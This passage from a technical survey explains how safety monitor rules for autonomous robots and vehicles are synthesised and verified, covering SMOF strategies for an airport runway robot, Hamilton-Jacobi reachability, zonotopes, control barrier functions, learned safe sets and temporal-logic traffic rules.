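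The engineers needed an intervention that would let the robot drive past a lamp without hitting it. After several rounds of discussion with Sterela, they chose a restriction on steering to the right, which keeps the robot from getting closer to the lamp. This works only for stationary obstacles, and all low obstacles in the model are assumed to be stationary.

With both interventions available, SMOF returned one strategy that was safe and universally permissive. The strategy applies the full stop in the 14 warning states with a tall obstacle, and the steering restriction in the two warning states where the robot is moving and a low obstacle is in line with the arm.

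The permissiveness of this strategy depends on the model's assumption that tall obstacles can move away at any time. If someone left a crate in front of the real robot, the robot would have to wait until somebody removed it.

### Several obstacles and 94 warning states

Masson's second model divides the surroundings into five zones, any number of which may contain obstacles at once, because a single point cannot represent a wall or two people on different sides of the robot. The zones are the area in front and to the left, the front right, the far right beyond the arm, the platform itself, and the strip under the arm. For three of the zones, the rules depend only on whether the zone is occupied. In the front right zone and under the arm, the monitor also distinguishes low obstacles from tall ones.

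This model was harder to write. In the first model, an obstacle had to pass through neighbouring positions, so it could not suddenly appear at the bumper. The zones have no such order, so Masson had to add constraints to prevent obstacles from appearing suddenly. Further variables record which lamps were near the robot when it stopped, so that none disappears while the robot is standing still.

The table compares the two models. Masson gives the numbers of warning states, and the other figures follow from her definitions.

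| | One obstacle | Five zones |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of observations | 54 | 144 |
| Catastrophic states | 2 | 48 |
| Warning states | 16 | 94 |
| Safe states | 36 | 2 |
| Possible assignments, at most | 4¹⁶ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4⁹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁵⁶ |

The last row counts the ways of assigning interventions to warning states. In each warning state, the monitor has four options: neither intervention, the full stop, the steering restriction, or both. Each additional warning state therefore multiplies the total by four. Preconditions exclude some assignments, so the figures are upper limits.

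A program that tried a million assignments per second would need 72 minutes to try every assignment for the first model and about 10⁴³ years for the second. The branch-and-bound search skips most assignments, but the variant that covers all the minimal strategies still did not finish in a realistic time. The fast variant ended after four minutes without finding a solution, although one existed.

The number of combinations of observations less than tripled, but the number of warning states grew much faster because nearly every state of the second model is a warning state. The only two safe states are those in which all five zones are empty and the robot is either moving or standing still.

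### Why checking succeeded where finding failed

The engineers then wrote a strategy for the five zones by hand, based on the solution for one obstacle. It has two rules:

- apply the full stop when any zone contains a tall obstacle, or one of unknown height;
- restrict steering to the right when there are only low obstacles in the front right zone or under the arm.

NuSMV confirmed that this strategy is safe and universally permissive. Both rules apply at once in some states, for example when a person stands in front of the robot and a lamp is at its front right. Both interventions are then necessary, because the lamp may be closer than the robot's braking distance.

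Checking was feasible because it deals with one strategy at a time, which is a small task for a model checker. Even with the variables that track the lamps, the model has at most 2,304 combinations of values, and NuSMV only had to test the safety formula, plus one reachability formula for each of the 96 non-catastrophic states. The search may have to repeat such tests for an enormous number of candidate strategies.

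The engineers also looked for a simpler strategy. SMOF decides how to respond to each warning state separately, so it can give different responses to two almost identical states. The handwritten rules consider each zone independently of the others. The five zones have seven occupied conditions in total, and each condition may or may not trigger each of the two interventions. A search limited to rules of this form would therefore have 2¹⁴, or 16,384, candidates, including the correct strategy. Such a search would miss any strategy that depends on a combination of zones, and somebody would have to know beforehand which form to try, as the engineers did here from the smaller model.

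LAAS-CNRS justifies the synthesis tool by saying that writing and checking rules by hand in NuSMV can be tedious and error-prone. For the largest model, the engineers still had to write and check the rules by hand. Masson states that the thesis does not solve this problem and suggests heuristic search as a possible solution. Checking also fails once a model has too many states, and a later section shows how quickly this happens in road traffic.

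### What to do when no strategy is acceptable

Masson's tools deal with a different failure, in which the model is small enough to search but contains no acceptable strategy. According to LAAS-CNRS, the cause is often universal permissiveness, a very demanding requirement. The user can change the observations, the interventions, the safety requirement or the permissiveness requirement, but the message "no solution" does not show which to change.

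Masson's diagnosis tool takes a safe strategy that is not permissive and tests each reachability formula separately. It lists the states that the system can no longer reach, then identifies the interventions responsible. For the five-zone model with a full stop as the only intervention, it found that the robot could never move with a lamp under its arm, which its task requires. It also found 89 states that the robot could not always reach again. The search had failed on this model, but the diagnosis worked because the tool only had to examine one given strategy.

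Another tool lets the user specify which states the machine needs for its tasks. The requirement then becomes AG EF req, where req describes a useful condition, such as driving at cruising speed. The system only has to be able to reach one state that satisfies req. Masson, Guiochet and colleagues published this method separately in *Tuning Permissiveness of Active Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems* (2018).

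The Kuka robot must not drive fast with its arm extended. If the monitor can only brake, the robot can never drive fast, even with its arm folded, so SMOF rejects this strategy. The strategy is still good enough if the robot's tasks don't require high speed. Otherwise, the engineers have to add an intervention, in this case a lock that keeps the arm from extending.

Dropping the requirement for all warning states would be easier, but it would allow a strategy that keeps the runway robot away from the lamps.

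Sometimes no safe strategy exists. The Kuka robot must not tilt an open box too far, but a monitor that can only stop the arm from rotating cannot prevent the robot from picking up a box with a gripper that is already tilted. The engineers considered applying the requirement only outside the storage area, where objects would fall from a greater height, or adding a lock for the gripper. The lock preserves the original requirement but needs its own reliable hardware or software.

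Masson also designed a method to help with such choices. It starts with imaginary interventions that block exactly the dangerous transitions, then generalises them into candidate interventions that an engineer might be able to build. Masson tried the method on examples but did not turn it into a tool.

Adding an intervention also enlarges the search. A third one would double the options in every warning state, raising the upper limit for the 16-state model from 4.3 × 10⁹ to 2.8 × 10¹⁴ assignments.

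### Conflicts between separately generated rules

SMOF generates a strategy for each invariant separately. This keeps the models small, because a joint model would have to combine all their states. But a strategy that is safe in its own model may interfere with another strategy.

Masson's car had to brake for the car ahead and speed up for the one behind. This conflict can arise if the two rules come from separate models, one containing only the car ahead and the other only the car behind. Each rule is then correct in its own model.

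SMOF checks for such cases by merging the models. Two models may use different classes for the same quantity. For example, the runway robot's speed has three classes in the speed model, but only "stopped" and "moving" in the collision model. The merged model has four speed classes, which are compatible with both models. If any strategy triggers an intervention, the effect then applies in every model that includes that intervention.

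NuSMV easily detects a direct contradiction, such as increasing and decreasing the same quantity. The user has to list other incompatible pairs of interventions, and for each pair i and j the program checks the formula AG ¬(i ∧ j), which holds if the monitor never uses both together. The program also repeats the permissiveness checks, because an intervention for one hazard may block states that the machine needs elsewhere.

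The four strategies for the runway robot passed, but this is little evidence that strategies for driving in traffic would pass too. All of the robot's interventions slow it down, stop it or limit its steering, so none could require it to speed up while another required it to brake.

The check finds conflicts but does not resolve them. For the car between two others, the engineers could allow acceleration only when the road ahead is clear, but the car would then be unprotected from behind in the situation that caused the conflict. A lane change would help if the next lane were free. The engineers could also decide that the car is not responsible for being hit from behind, which removes the second rule. Masson made this choice for the runway robot, and the RSS rules from the previous section avoid the conflict in a similar way. They could also rank the rules by priority, a method that researchers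 have developed mainly for traffic law.

### Later work on vehicles

LAAS-CNRS lists three robots on which its researchers have used SMOF, none of them a road car: the Kuka factory robot, Sterela's runway robot and an agricultural robot from Kuhn that feeds livestock.

Masson describes early work on an automated vehicle with KTH, a university in Stockholm. The researchers designed an intervention that selects one of several precomputed trajectories to bring the vehicle to a safe place, usually outside the traffic lane. This is better than stopping in the lane, but there may be no suitable trajectory. They therefore combined this intervention with slowing down, which makes the vehicle more likely to find a trajectory, and with an emergency stop in case it finds none.

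SMOF's definitions do not cover this combination, because under them an intervention always takes effect once its preconditions hold. Masson proposes giving each intervention a cost and a probability of success. The synthesis would then search for the lowest-cost strategy that still guarantees safety, perhaps with a probabilistic model checker.

*Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* applies the first part of the procedure to vehicles. It derives a monitor's rules from a hazard and risk analysis that accounts for the vehicle's operating mode and surroundings at the time of the hazard. When the vehicle violates a rule, the monitor triggers a return to a safe state.

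Whatever its rules, a monitor can respond to a tall obstacle only if the sensors and software detect one, and in a modern vehicle that software is often a neural network. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024), which two of the researchers behind SMOF, Guiochet and Waeselynck, later co-wrote, surveys monitors that check such networks for errors.

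## Computing the set of safe states numerically

When a car can only brake in a straight line, a short formula gives its stopping distance. Steering at speed makes the problem harder. A common simple model describes the car by its position (x, y), heading θ and speed v. The coordinates x and y change at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ, and the controller chooses the acceleration and steering angle. Whether the car can still avoid a lorry depends on the best combination of braking and swerving, which generally has no convenient formula. An algorithm that looks for such a formula may then find nothing, but a computer can still calculate the controllable invariant numerically.

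### The value function

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen et al., 2017) describes a method that handles nonlinear motion, bounded disturbances and safe sets of any shape. For two cars, it starts from a function ℓ(z), which gives the distance between them in state z and is negative if they overlap. The value function V(z, t) is the smallest distance over the next |t| seconds if the ego vehicle does its best to keep away and the other car does its best to cause a collision. Time runs up to zero, so t = −5 means five seconds remain. The ego vehicle can avoid a collision for that long if V is positive, whereas a negative V means the other car can force one.

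Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, give the equation for V, known as the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

∂V/∂t + min{0, max min ∇V · f(z, a, b)} = 0, with V(z, 0) = ℓ(z)

Its parts are:

- f(z, a, b), the rate at which the state changes when the ego vehicle uses the controls a and the other car uses b;
- ∇V · f, the resulting rate of change of V, since the gradient ∇V describes how V depends on each variable;
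- max min, the maximum over the ego vehicle's controls of the minimum over the other car's controls;
- the minimum with zero, which lets V only fall as the time horizon grows, because a collision counts even if the cars have separated again by the end.

A solver starts from V = ℓ at time zero and works backwards until V stops changing. The states where V is still positive are those from which the ego vehicle can stay safe forever.

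For the stationary lorry, school mechanics gives V = g − v²/2B, the gap that would remain after full braking, where g is the present gap, v the car's speed and B the full braking rate. If the car accelerates at a, the gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed grows at the rate a, so V changes at the rate −v − va/B. This rate is largest under full braking (a = −B), where it is zero, so the formula solves the equation. For a car that steers, the solver does the same calculation at every point of a grid.

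### The game against the other driver

The order of max and min gives the other car the advantage of choosing its controls knowing what the ego vehicle is doing at that instant, although not what the ego vehicle will do later. Real drivers don't react like this, but Bansal and colleagues explain that the game has to cover the worst movement they could make. The same reasoning applies to gusts of wind.

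Leung and colleagues show that several published safety concepts solve versions of this game with different assumptions about the two vehicles:

| Safety concept | What the vehicles may do | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | Anything physically possible | The ego vehicle avoids a collision, the other seeks one |
| Forward reachable sets | Anything physically possible | Both seek a collision |
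| Safety Force Field (NVIDIA) | Only procedures that end in a stop | Both seek a collision |
| RSS | Only a fixed deceleration along and across the lane | No choice |
| Constant motion | Only the present speed and steering | No choice |

Their version of RSS leaves out the response time, which they say one can add by letting the permitted controls change over time.

An engineer can also choose assumptions between these extremes. In one example, a car merges in front of a faster one. The researchers narrow the faster car's steering and acceleration limits because it has less responsibility for avoiding a collision. The merging car keeps its full steering and acceleration but has a lower maximum speed. The resulting unsafe set differs substantially from the one with equal limits, although the equation and the definition of a collision are the same.

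### Reading a rule off the result

The finished value function V gives both the condition and the response of a safety rule. The condition is that V stays above a margin, and the response is the control that achieves the maximum in the equation. For steering, this response is usually at one of the limits. If turning left raises V, the best response is to turn left as hard as possible.

A monitor that uses this rule overrides the driving software only when V falls to the margin. The solver has computed V in advance, so the monitor only has to look it up in a table. The margin must be at least as large as the most V can fall before the next decision. In the lorry example, this is the 13.7 metres that the half-second between decisions adds to the required gap.

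### Counting the grid points

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 50 grid points for each of a vehicle's four variables, one vehicle needs 50⁴ points, two need 50⁸ and three need 50¹². The table below assumes four bytes for each value of V.

| Situation | Variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | 4 | 6.25 million | 25 MB |
| Two vehicles, relative coordinates | 5 | 312.5 million | 1.25 GB |
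| Two vehicles | 8 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 156 TB |
| Three vehicles, relative coordinates | 9 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 7,800 TB |
| Three vehicles | 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 980 million TB |

Whether two cars collide depends on where they are in relation to each other, so Leung and colleagues use relative coordinates. These describe the two cars with five variables: two for their relative position, one for their relative heading and one for each speed. This saves three variables, which shrinks the table by a factor of 50³, or 125,000. With three vehicles the saving is still three variables, and each further vehicle still adds four. The relative coordinates also leave out where the cars are on the road, so the solver can't check whether a swerve would take the ego vehicle over the kerb.

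If both speeds are constant, three variables are enough for two vehicles. Researchers use this case, called Air3D, as a standard benchmark.

*OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) presents a solver for up to six variables. Bui and colleagues consider six the practical limit on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. Even six variables require a coarser grid than the one above, because 50⁶ values would take 62.5 GB. Bui and colleagues also report that an older toolbox that many researchers use could not handle large problems with more than four variables.

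Newer solvers are much faster but handle no more variables. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents one for a single workstation graphics card. It solves Air3D on 51³ points in 9 milliseconds and a pursuit problem with four variables on 31⁴ points in 16 milliseconds. On 51⁴ points, the pursuit problem takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times a second. If the card had unlimited memory and the time per point stayed the same, two vehicles with eight variables would take about two weeks and three vehicles about 250,000 years. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the exponential growth is unchanged and that they "only move the constants".

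The speed is still useful because a solver that runs in the car can compute a new table when the grip changes. Earlier systems computed the table once, often over minutes or hours, and used it for the whole drive, so a table for dry asphalt would overestimate the braking power on a wet road.

Researchers call such solvers exact because their results converge to the true V as the grid becomes finer, but some error remains on any real grid. With 31 points across 100 metres of road, neighbouring points are 3.3 metres apart. Weekly and Bayen found that, with default settings, their unsafe set for the four-variable pursuit problem was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the one an established program computed. The difference came from how the grid's outer edge was treated and how much numerical smoothing was applied. Matching these settings reduced it to at most 0.6%. These settings matter for a safety rule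 because a monitor will not intervene in a dangerous state that the solver has left out of the unsafe set.

### Moving whole sets of states

Set propagation avoids the grid by storing only the outline of a set. A common choice is the zonotope, which has a centre c and several vectors g₁, g₂, …, called generators. It contains every point c + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …, where each λ lies between −1 and 1. In a plane, two generators make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon.

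Suppose the gap to the lorry is between 33 and 35 metres and the speed is between 19 and 21 m/s. The centre is (34, 20), and the generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The car then brakes for half a second at a constant rate between 5 and 7 m/s². The centre moves to (24.75, 17). The generator for the gap stays the same, while the one for the speed becomes (−0.5, 1), because a faster car gets closer to the lorry. The unknown braking rate adds a third generator, (0.125, −0.5). The gap is now between 23.1 and 26.4 metres. This calculation covers every starting state and braking rate in these ranges.

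For eight variables and 20 generators, the computer stores 168 numbers, compared with 3.9 × 10¹³ for the grid. The computational complexity of many set propagation methods grows only polynomially with the number of variables, as Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) note in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*.

The zonotope's simple shape also limits the method. Steering bends the set, so the tool has to approximate the motion and enlarge the zonotope to cover the error. This is cautious, but the sets may become too large to be useful. A zonotope also has no holes or gaps, so if a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side, no single zonotope can contain both routes without including the obstacle between them.

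To derive a rule, an algorithm searches for a zonotope of states and actions that meets three conditions:

- after each interval between decisions, the vehicle is back in the set;
- during the interval, it never enters a forbidden state;
- every action in the set is within the vehicle's abilities.

If these conditions hold for one interval, they hold for every later one, so the vehicle stays safe indefinitely. The rule is less cautious because it lets the vehicle briefly leave the set between decisions, provided that the vehicle stays out of forbidden states. Schäfer and others developed an optimisation program that looks for the zonotope with the largest volume. The classical procedure looks for the largest possible set of any shape by repeatedly removing states from which the vehicle can't remain in the set, but Hellwig and colleagues point out that it usually never finishes.

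### Turning computed sets into proofs

Numerical tools round their results, and their code is too complicated to prove correct at reasonable cost. Hellwig and colleagues therefore check the computed set with KeYmaera X, the proof program that Mitsch and colleagues used for their robots. KeYmaera X cannot handle such large sets with its general procedure for arithmetic, so the researchers divide the work into steps:

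1. The numerical tool computes the set of states and actions as a zonotope.
2. A conversion program replaces its rounded decimals with exact fractions.
3. KeYmaera X approximates the motion during one interval by a polynomial and proves a limit on the error.
4. From the polynomial and the error limit, the method constructs one zonotope that contains all possible states at the end of the interval and another that covers the whole interval.
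5. A numerical solver looks for a witness, a small table of numbers showing that one zonotope lies inside another. It does this for the conditions on returning to the set and avoiding forbidden states.
6. KeYmaera X checks the witness, and a general theorem then extends safety from one interval to the whole drive.

The fifth step separates finding a solution from checking it, as with the runway robot, where checking a strategy was much easier than finding one. The solver can use fast, imprecise arithmetic because KeYmaera X checks the result exactly. The theorem still holds for a witness with small rounding errors, as long as the inner zonotope fits with some margin.

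The method has been tried on only two small examples, each with two state variables: a one-kilogram mass pushed along a line by a limited force (position and speed), and a model of a jet engine (mass flow and pressure). The researchers checked by eye on a plot that the zonotopes lay inside one another, although their theorem could have provided a proof. The formal model also leaves out disturbances. For the moving mass, the numerical tool allowed for disturbances that change the position at up to 0.1 m/s, but the proven error limit is about a millionth of a metre per second. The examples show how to connect the tools, but they do not yet include a complete machine-checked proof, and neither models a car in traffic.

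### Control barrier functions

A monitor that does nothing until V reaches its margin and then brakes fully makes for an uncomfortable ride. Control barrier functions make the intervention gradual. Such a function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the simplest version, the vehicle may use only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. Closer to the edge, it must fall more slowly, and on the edge itself it must not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. After t seconds, h is at least e^(−αt) times its initial value, so it never becomes negative.

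The filter replaces the driving software's command with the closest action that satisfies the inequality. If the motion depends linearly on the controls, finding that action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

For the lorry, h can be the gap that remains after full braking. The inequality then limits the acceleration to at most B(αh/v − 1). At 20 m/s, with B = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the lorry is 60 metres away. At 53.3 metres it may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 43.3 metres it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 33.3 metres it must brake fully. If the software commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 53.3 metres, the filter changes it to zero.

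The inequality has to hold at all times, including between the controller's decisions. With α = 10, the inequality allows a car 36 metres from the lorry to accelerate at 2 m/s², although the car needs 47.0 metres if its next decision comes half a second later.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. In every state where h is zero or positive, at least one available action must satisfy the inequality, so finding a valid h in effect means finding a controllable invariant. The gap itself, though an obvious candidate, is not a valid h. At 20 m/s and 15 metres from the lorry, the gap shrinks by 20 metres per second, while the inequality with α = 1 allows only 15. Braking cannot reduce the speed instantly, so no action satisfies the inequality and the filter cannot return one.

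One way to search for h is to restrict it to polynomials and use an optimisation method called sum-of-squares programming. According to Hellwig and colleagues, this either requires a suitable controller beforehand or scales poorly because the optimisation has so many variables. The value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can also serve as h, but it has to be computed on the grid. *CN-CBF* (2026) uses this value function as the target for training a neural network. In their review of automated driving, Mehdipour and colleagues cite three studies that express safety requirements through control barrier functions. All three are about vehicle following, where a formula for h is relatively easy to find.

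### Learning the safe set

A neural network can store an approximation of V without a grid. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. It measures how much the network violates the equation at random states, then adjusts the network to reduce the error. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that the network's form ensures that V equals ℓ at the final time, and that training gradually works backwards from there. The paper also reports that DeepReach struggles with high-dimensional systems that have complex motion and constraints.

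*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of this kind on a drone moving vertically, a quadrotor with 13 variables and an artificial system with 40. It used a million simulations from random states for each system to measure the false-safe rate, which is the percentage of supposedly safe states from which the learned controller failed. It also counted in how many of 100 two-dimensional slices through the 40-variable system the predicted boundary had the wrong number of curves.

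| Method | False-safe, vertical drone | False-safe, 13 variables | False-safe, 40 variables | Wrong number of curves, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 81.38% | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 1.41% | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 2.58% | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

These results use each method's best learning rate, which controls how quickly the network changes during training. On the drone, DeepReach labelled almost every state safe.

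No method was best throughout. MPC-DeepReach had the lowest false-safe rate with 40 variables, but on some slices it labelled every state the same and so missed the boundary. Such slices make up a tiny part of a 40-dimensional space, so the errors hardly affect the overall rate. They still matter for a monitor, which intervenes near the boundary and uses the gradient of V there to choose its response. Even a rate of 0.25% means that one in 400 states labelled safe leads to failure. The accident rate could differ because real vehicles don't visit all states equally often.

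Lee and colleagues' method, Contract2Reach, divides the time horizon into slices and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. It calculates two estimates of V for each training state and uses the lower one, so that errors tend to be on the side of caution. The researchers prove that the underlying calculation converges to the true V as its steps become smaller, but the proof assumes exact calculation, and the networks only approximate V in each slice. A separate theorem bounds the effect of this approximation, but it assumes a known bound on the training error in every state, which a million samples cannot provide.

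In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) demonstrate their method on F1Tenth, a platform for racing small model cars, with more than 16,000 input values. These values describe what the car observes around it, so their number is not directly comparable with the quadrotor's 13 variables. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) mentions neural barrier functions tested with up to 16 state variables, and stresses that such learned safe sets are approximate and carry no formal guarantee.

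Two approaches recover part of the guarantee. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network towards an unsafe set that is deliberately too large, and reports fewer collisions in simulation. The extra size leaves some room for mistakes, since DeepReach-style methods reproduce V exactly only if the error is zero everywhere. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) and *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) check the trained network statistically. In the simplest such test, if about 6,900 states chosen at random from the computed safe set all turn out to be safe in simulation, one can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.1% of the states in the set are unsafe. Reducing that share to one in a billion would take about 6.9 billion simulations without a failure. The result also depends on the model and on how the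 test chooses its states. A proof for every state would require verifying the network itself, which takes a lot of computation even for networks of moderate size.

### Learning the assumptions from driving data

A network trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation still depends on the limits the engineer sets on each vehicle's steering and acceleration. Leung and colleagues propose learning these limits from driving data. Drivers rarely steer sharply at high speed, for example, so a rule that allows for full steering at every speed is too cautious. In one of their examples, each car's steering limit falls to 20% of its full value at top speed, and its acceleration limit falls to 20% at the lowest speed. These limits noticeably change the unsafe set, but the researchers chose them by hand and left learning them to future research.

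They doubt that traffic recordings are enough for this purpose, because a recording shows what a driver did but not whether another manoeuvre would have been acceptable. They suggest asking people to label how safe a situation is and which alternatives they would prefer, and making sure the data include enough dangerous situations. The calculation could treat visibility and grip as separate quantities, so that fog or ice would change both the measure of safety and the permitted actions.

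Learned limits would have the same weakness as RSS parameters calibrated on everyday traffic. If the data contain no driver who swerves violently at high speed, the game excludes that manoeuvre, and a positive V does not guarantee safety against it.

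## Generating rules from traffic law

A car can run a red light or overtake on the wrong side without hitting anything, so an algorithm cannot derive the rules against these actions from a model of motion. The rules come from traffic acts, court decisions and driving manuals, which are written in ordinary language. Turning this text into a rule that a vehicle can enforce takes two steps. First, formalisation translates the text into a logical formula. Reactive synthesis then computes a controller that satisfies the formula for any behaviour of other road users that meets stated assumptions.

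### One traffic rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what happens in the course of a single drive. Its building blocks are statements that are true or false at each moment. Two are enough for a car at a give-way sign:

- p, a vehicle with priority is approaching;
- e, the ego vehicle is entering the junction.

The rule is then

G(p → ¬e)

G ("always"), F ("at some point") and ¬ ("not") have the same meaning as in SMOF's formulas, and the arrow means "if … then". The formula therefore means that whenever a vehicle with priority is approaching, the ego vehicle must not be entering the junction. LTL has no symbols for "on every path" and "on some path", because each formula describes a single drive and the vehicle has to satisfy it on every drive. LTL also uses X ("at the next moment") and U ("until").

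The operator U ("until") is easy to misuse because it requires its second part to come true at some point. A driving instructor might say that the car must stay out of the junction until nobody is approaching, which suggests the formula G(p → (¬e U ¬p)), where p means that someone is approaching and ¬e that the car stays out. If the traffic never stopped, this formula would be false even though the car had waited as it should. Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, defines a "weak until" that doesn't require the second part to come true. With this operator, the formula is equivalent to G(p → ¬e). Mehdipour and colleagues give the example G(por → (sd U pos)), where the car slows down (sd) if a pedestrian is on the road (por) until she is on the pavement (pos). If U is read strictly, the car breaks this rule when the pedestrian never reaches the pavement.

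The give-way formula is a safety property, which in logic means that any violation can be shown from a finite part of a drive. "The car enters the junction again and again", or GF e, is a liveness property. No recording can prove a violation of it, because the car might still enter later. A runtime monitor can therefore detect a breach of the give-way rule but not a failure to make progress. The logical term "safety" also covers rules that have little to do with danger. Mehdipour and colleagues mention "stay in lane at all times", which a driver has to break to prepare for a left turn.

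### Words that need numbers

Most of the difficulty lies in p and e. If the ego vehicle needs four seconds to cross, a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in that time and one at 80 km/h travels 89, so no single distance can define "approaching". Someone must also decide whether the ego vehicle may make the other driver brake slightly.

Kuhlmann's (2014) master's thesis, *LTL specifications for Highway Lane Changing Maneuvers of Highly Automated Vehicles*, works through Dutch traffic rules and customs in this way.

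| Rule in words | Number in the thesis |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 1.2 seconds |
| Do not exceed the speed limit | The limit plus 3% |
| Return to the right lane after overtaking | Unless the car would have to overtake again within 10 seconds |
| Squeeze into dense traffic only at a matching speed | Within 2 km/h, after indicating for at least 2 seconds |

The Dutch rule of thumb for the gap is two seconds. Kuhlmann shortened it to 1.2 seconds, or 40 metres at 120 km/h, because an automated system reacts faster than a person. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula requires 45.7 metres at that speed, even with the values that gave the shortest gap in the earlier table. A car could therefore obey the thesis's rule while following at a distance that RSS counts as dangerous.

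LTL records only the order of events, so researchers use other logics for rules with deadlines and limits. In metric temporal logic, sd U[0,5] stop means that the car slows to a stop within five seconds. In signal temporal logic, G[0,T](v < vmax) means that the speed stays below the limit for the length T of the drive. This logic also measures how well a drive satisfies a formula. In a 50 km/h zone, a car that peaks at 47 km/h has a margin of 3, and one that peaks at 55 has a margin of −5. Mehdipour and colleagues found that signal temporal logic is the preferred logic for rules of the road.

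### Extracting rules from driving manuals

Traffic rules differ between countries and even states, so formalising all of them by hand would take a long time. In *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas automated part of the work for 16 driving manuals, 13 from the United States and three from Australia. Their program uses keywords and grammar instead of a large language model. It finds sentences that contain words such as "if", splits each into a condition and a consequence, and reduces both to a subject, a verb and an object. For example, it turned a sentence about level crossings into a rule that a driver who sees a train waits until it passes and then crosses the tracks.

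The program extracted 708 rules, of which 169 were correct. The researchers corrected the other 539 by hand, comparing each with the sentence it came from. Some errors were obvious because the software that read the PDF files had split words. For example, a Tasmanian warning about cyclists became "if (travel, oo, ride), then (self, co, b)".

A manual's style strongly affected how many rules the program could extract. California's 69 pages yielded 90 rules because the manual often uses "if" sentences, while New Jersey's 93 pages yielded 45. In Ohio's manual, drivers must keep to the right half of the road "except" in five listed cases, and the program could not process the list. Other extracted rules were accurate, but a vehicle could not use them directly. For example, one was that a driver who blocks a junction gets a ticket, which a person still has to turn into a rule against blocking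 junctions.

The program dropped a condition from one rule that looked correct. The rule required a car in a junction to continue through it, but the manual's sentence applies only when the driver sees an emergency vehicle.

### Rules written by language models

A language model copes better with lists, exceptions and unusual phrasing. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, use one to write rules from goals that a person states in ordinary language. Their pipeline has four stages:

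1. The model breaks the goal down into candidate causes, which are conditions that would help to achieve it.
2. It merges causes that overlap.
3. It translates each cause into first-order logic, a notation for statements such as "for every vehicle x".
4. It judges which causes the goal cannot do without, and which smallest sets of causes are enough to achieve it.

In the fourth stage the model works with the causes in ordinary language, because Rehan and colleagues observed that it reasons better that way. A separate verification engine uses the formulas to check whether a rule is grammatical and refers only to things represented in the system, whether it contradicts existing rules, and whether it preserves the required safety properties. A rule must pass all three checks before it enters the knowledge base.

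The researchers tried the four stages on two driving goals with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They instructed it to rely only on a given list of legal and physical principles. The legal principles came from an earlier formalisation of German traffic rules, but the researchers had used ChatGPT to add principles of both kinds, so a language model had written some of the principles meant to constrain GPT-4o mini.

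| | Merging into heavy traffic | Keeping a constant speed on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate causes | 8 | 8 |
| After merging overlaps | 4 | 6 |
| Necessary when judged one by one | 2 | 3 |
| Minimal necessary sets | 4 | 3 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | 1 | 2 |

Rehan and colleagues conclude that the pipeline can derive minimal sets of rules and express them as logical constraints, but the details are less convincing. For merging, the model classified only two causes, control of the vehicle and a suitable speed, as necessary on their own. It then listed each of the four causes, including sufficient distance from other vehicles, as a necessary set by itself. The researchers take this as evidence that some causes matter only in combination, but each of these sets contains only one cause, so the two outputs seem to contradict each other.

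For constant speed, one of the sufficient sets of conditions is an attentive driver, a legal speed, enough grip and no sudden changes in traffic. Because this set does not include a clear road, a car could keep its speed with a broken-down lorry ahead, as long as the traffic did not change suddenly.

The published formulas have similar problems. The model translated "driver maintains control of the vehicle" as

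∀x(¬collide(x) ← sd_front(x) ∧ sd_rear(x) ∧ ¬lane_change(x))

One rule is that, for every vehicle x (∀x), x does not collide if it has a safe distance in front and (∧) behind and is not changing lanes. This rule does not cover cross traffic. It was also meant to cover merging, but it does not apply to a merging car because merging usually involves changing lanes. The model translated "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" as a rule that distances are safe whenever traffic is not dense. The original was a requirement on the vehicle, but the formula is a factual claim, which is false because a car can follow another too closely on an otherwise empty road.

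Rehan and colleagues report results only for writing rules, not for the verification engine. They leave automatically detecting and resolving conflicts with existing rules to future work, and they acknowledge that the output depends heavily on how the prompts are worded. Newer models would probably write better formulas, but the experiment gives no accuracy figure to compare them with, unlike the work on driving manuals, where 169 of 708 rules were correct.

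### What the checks cannot catch

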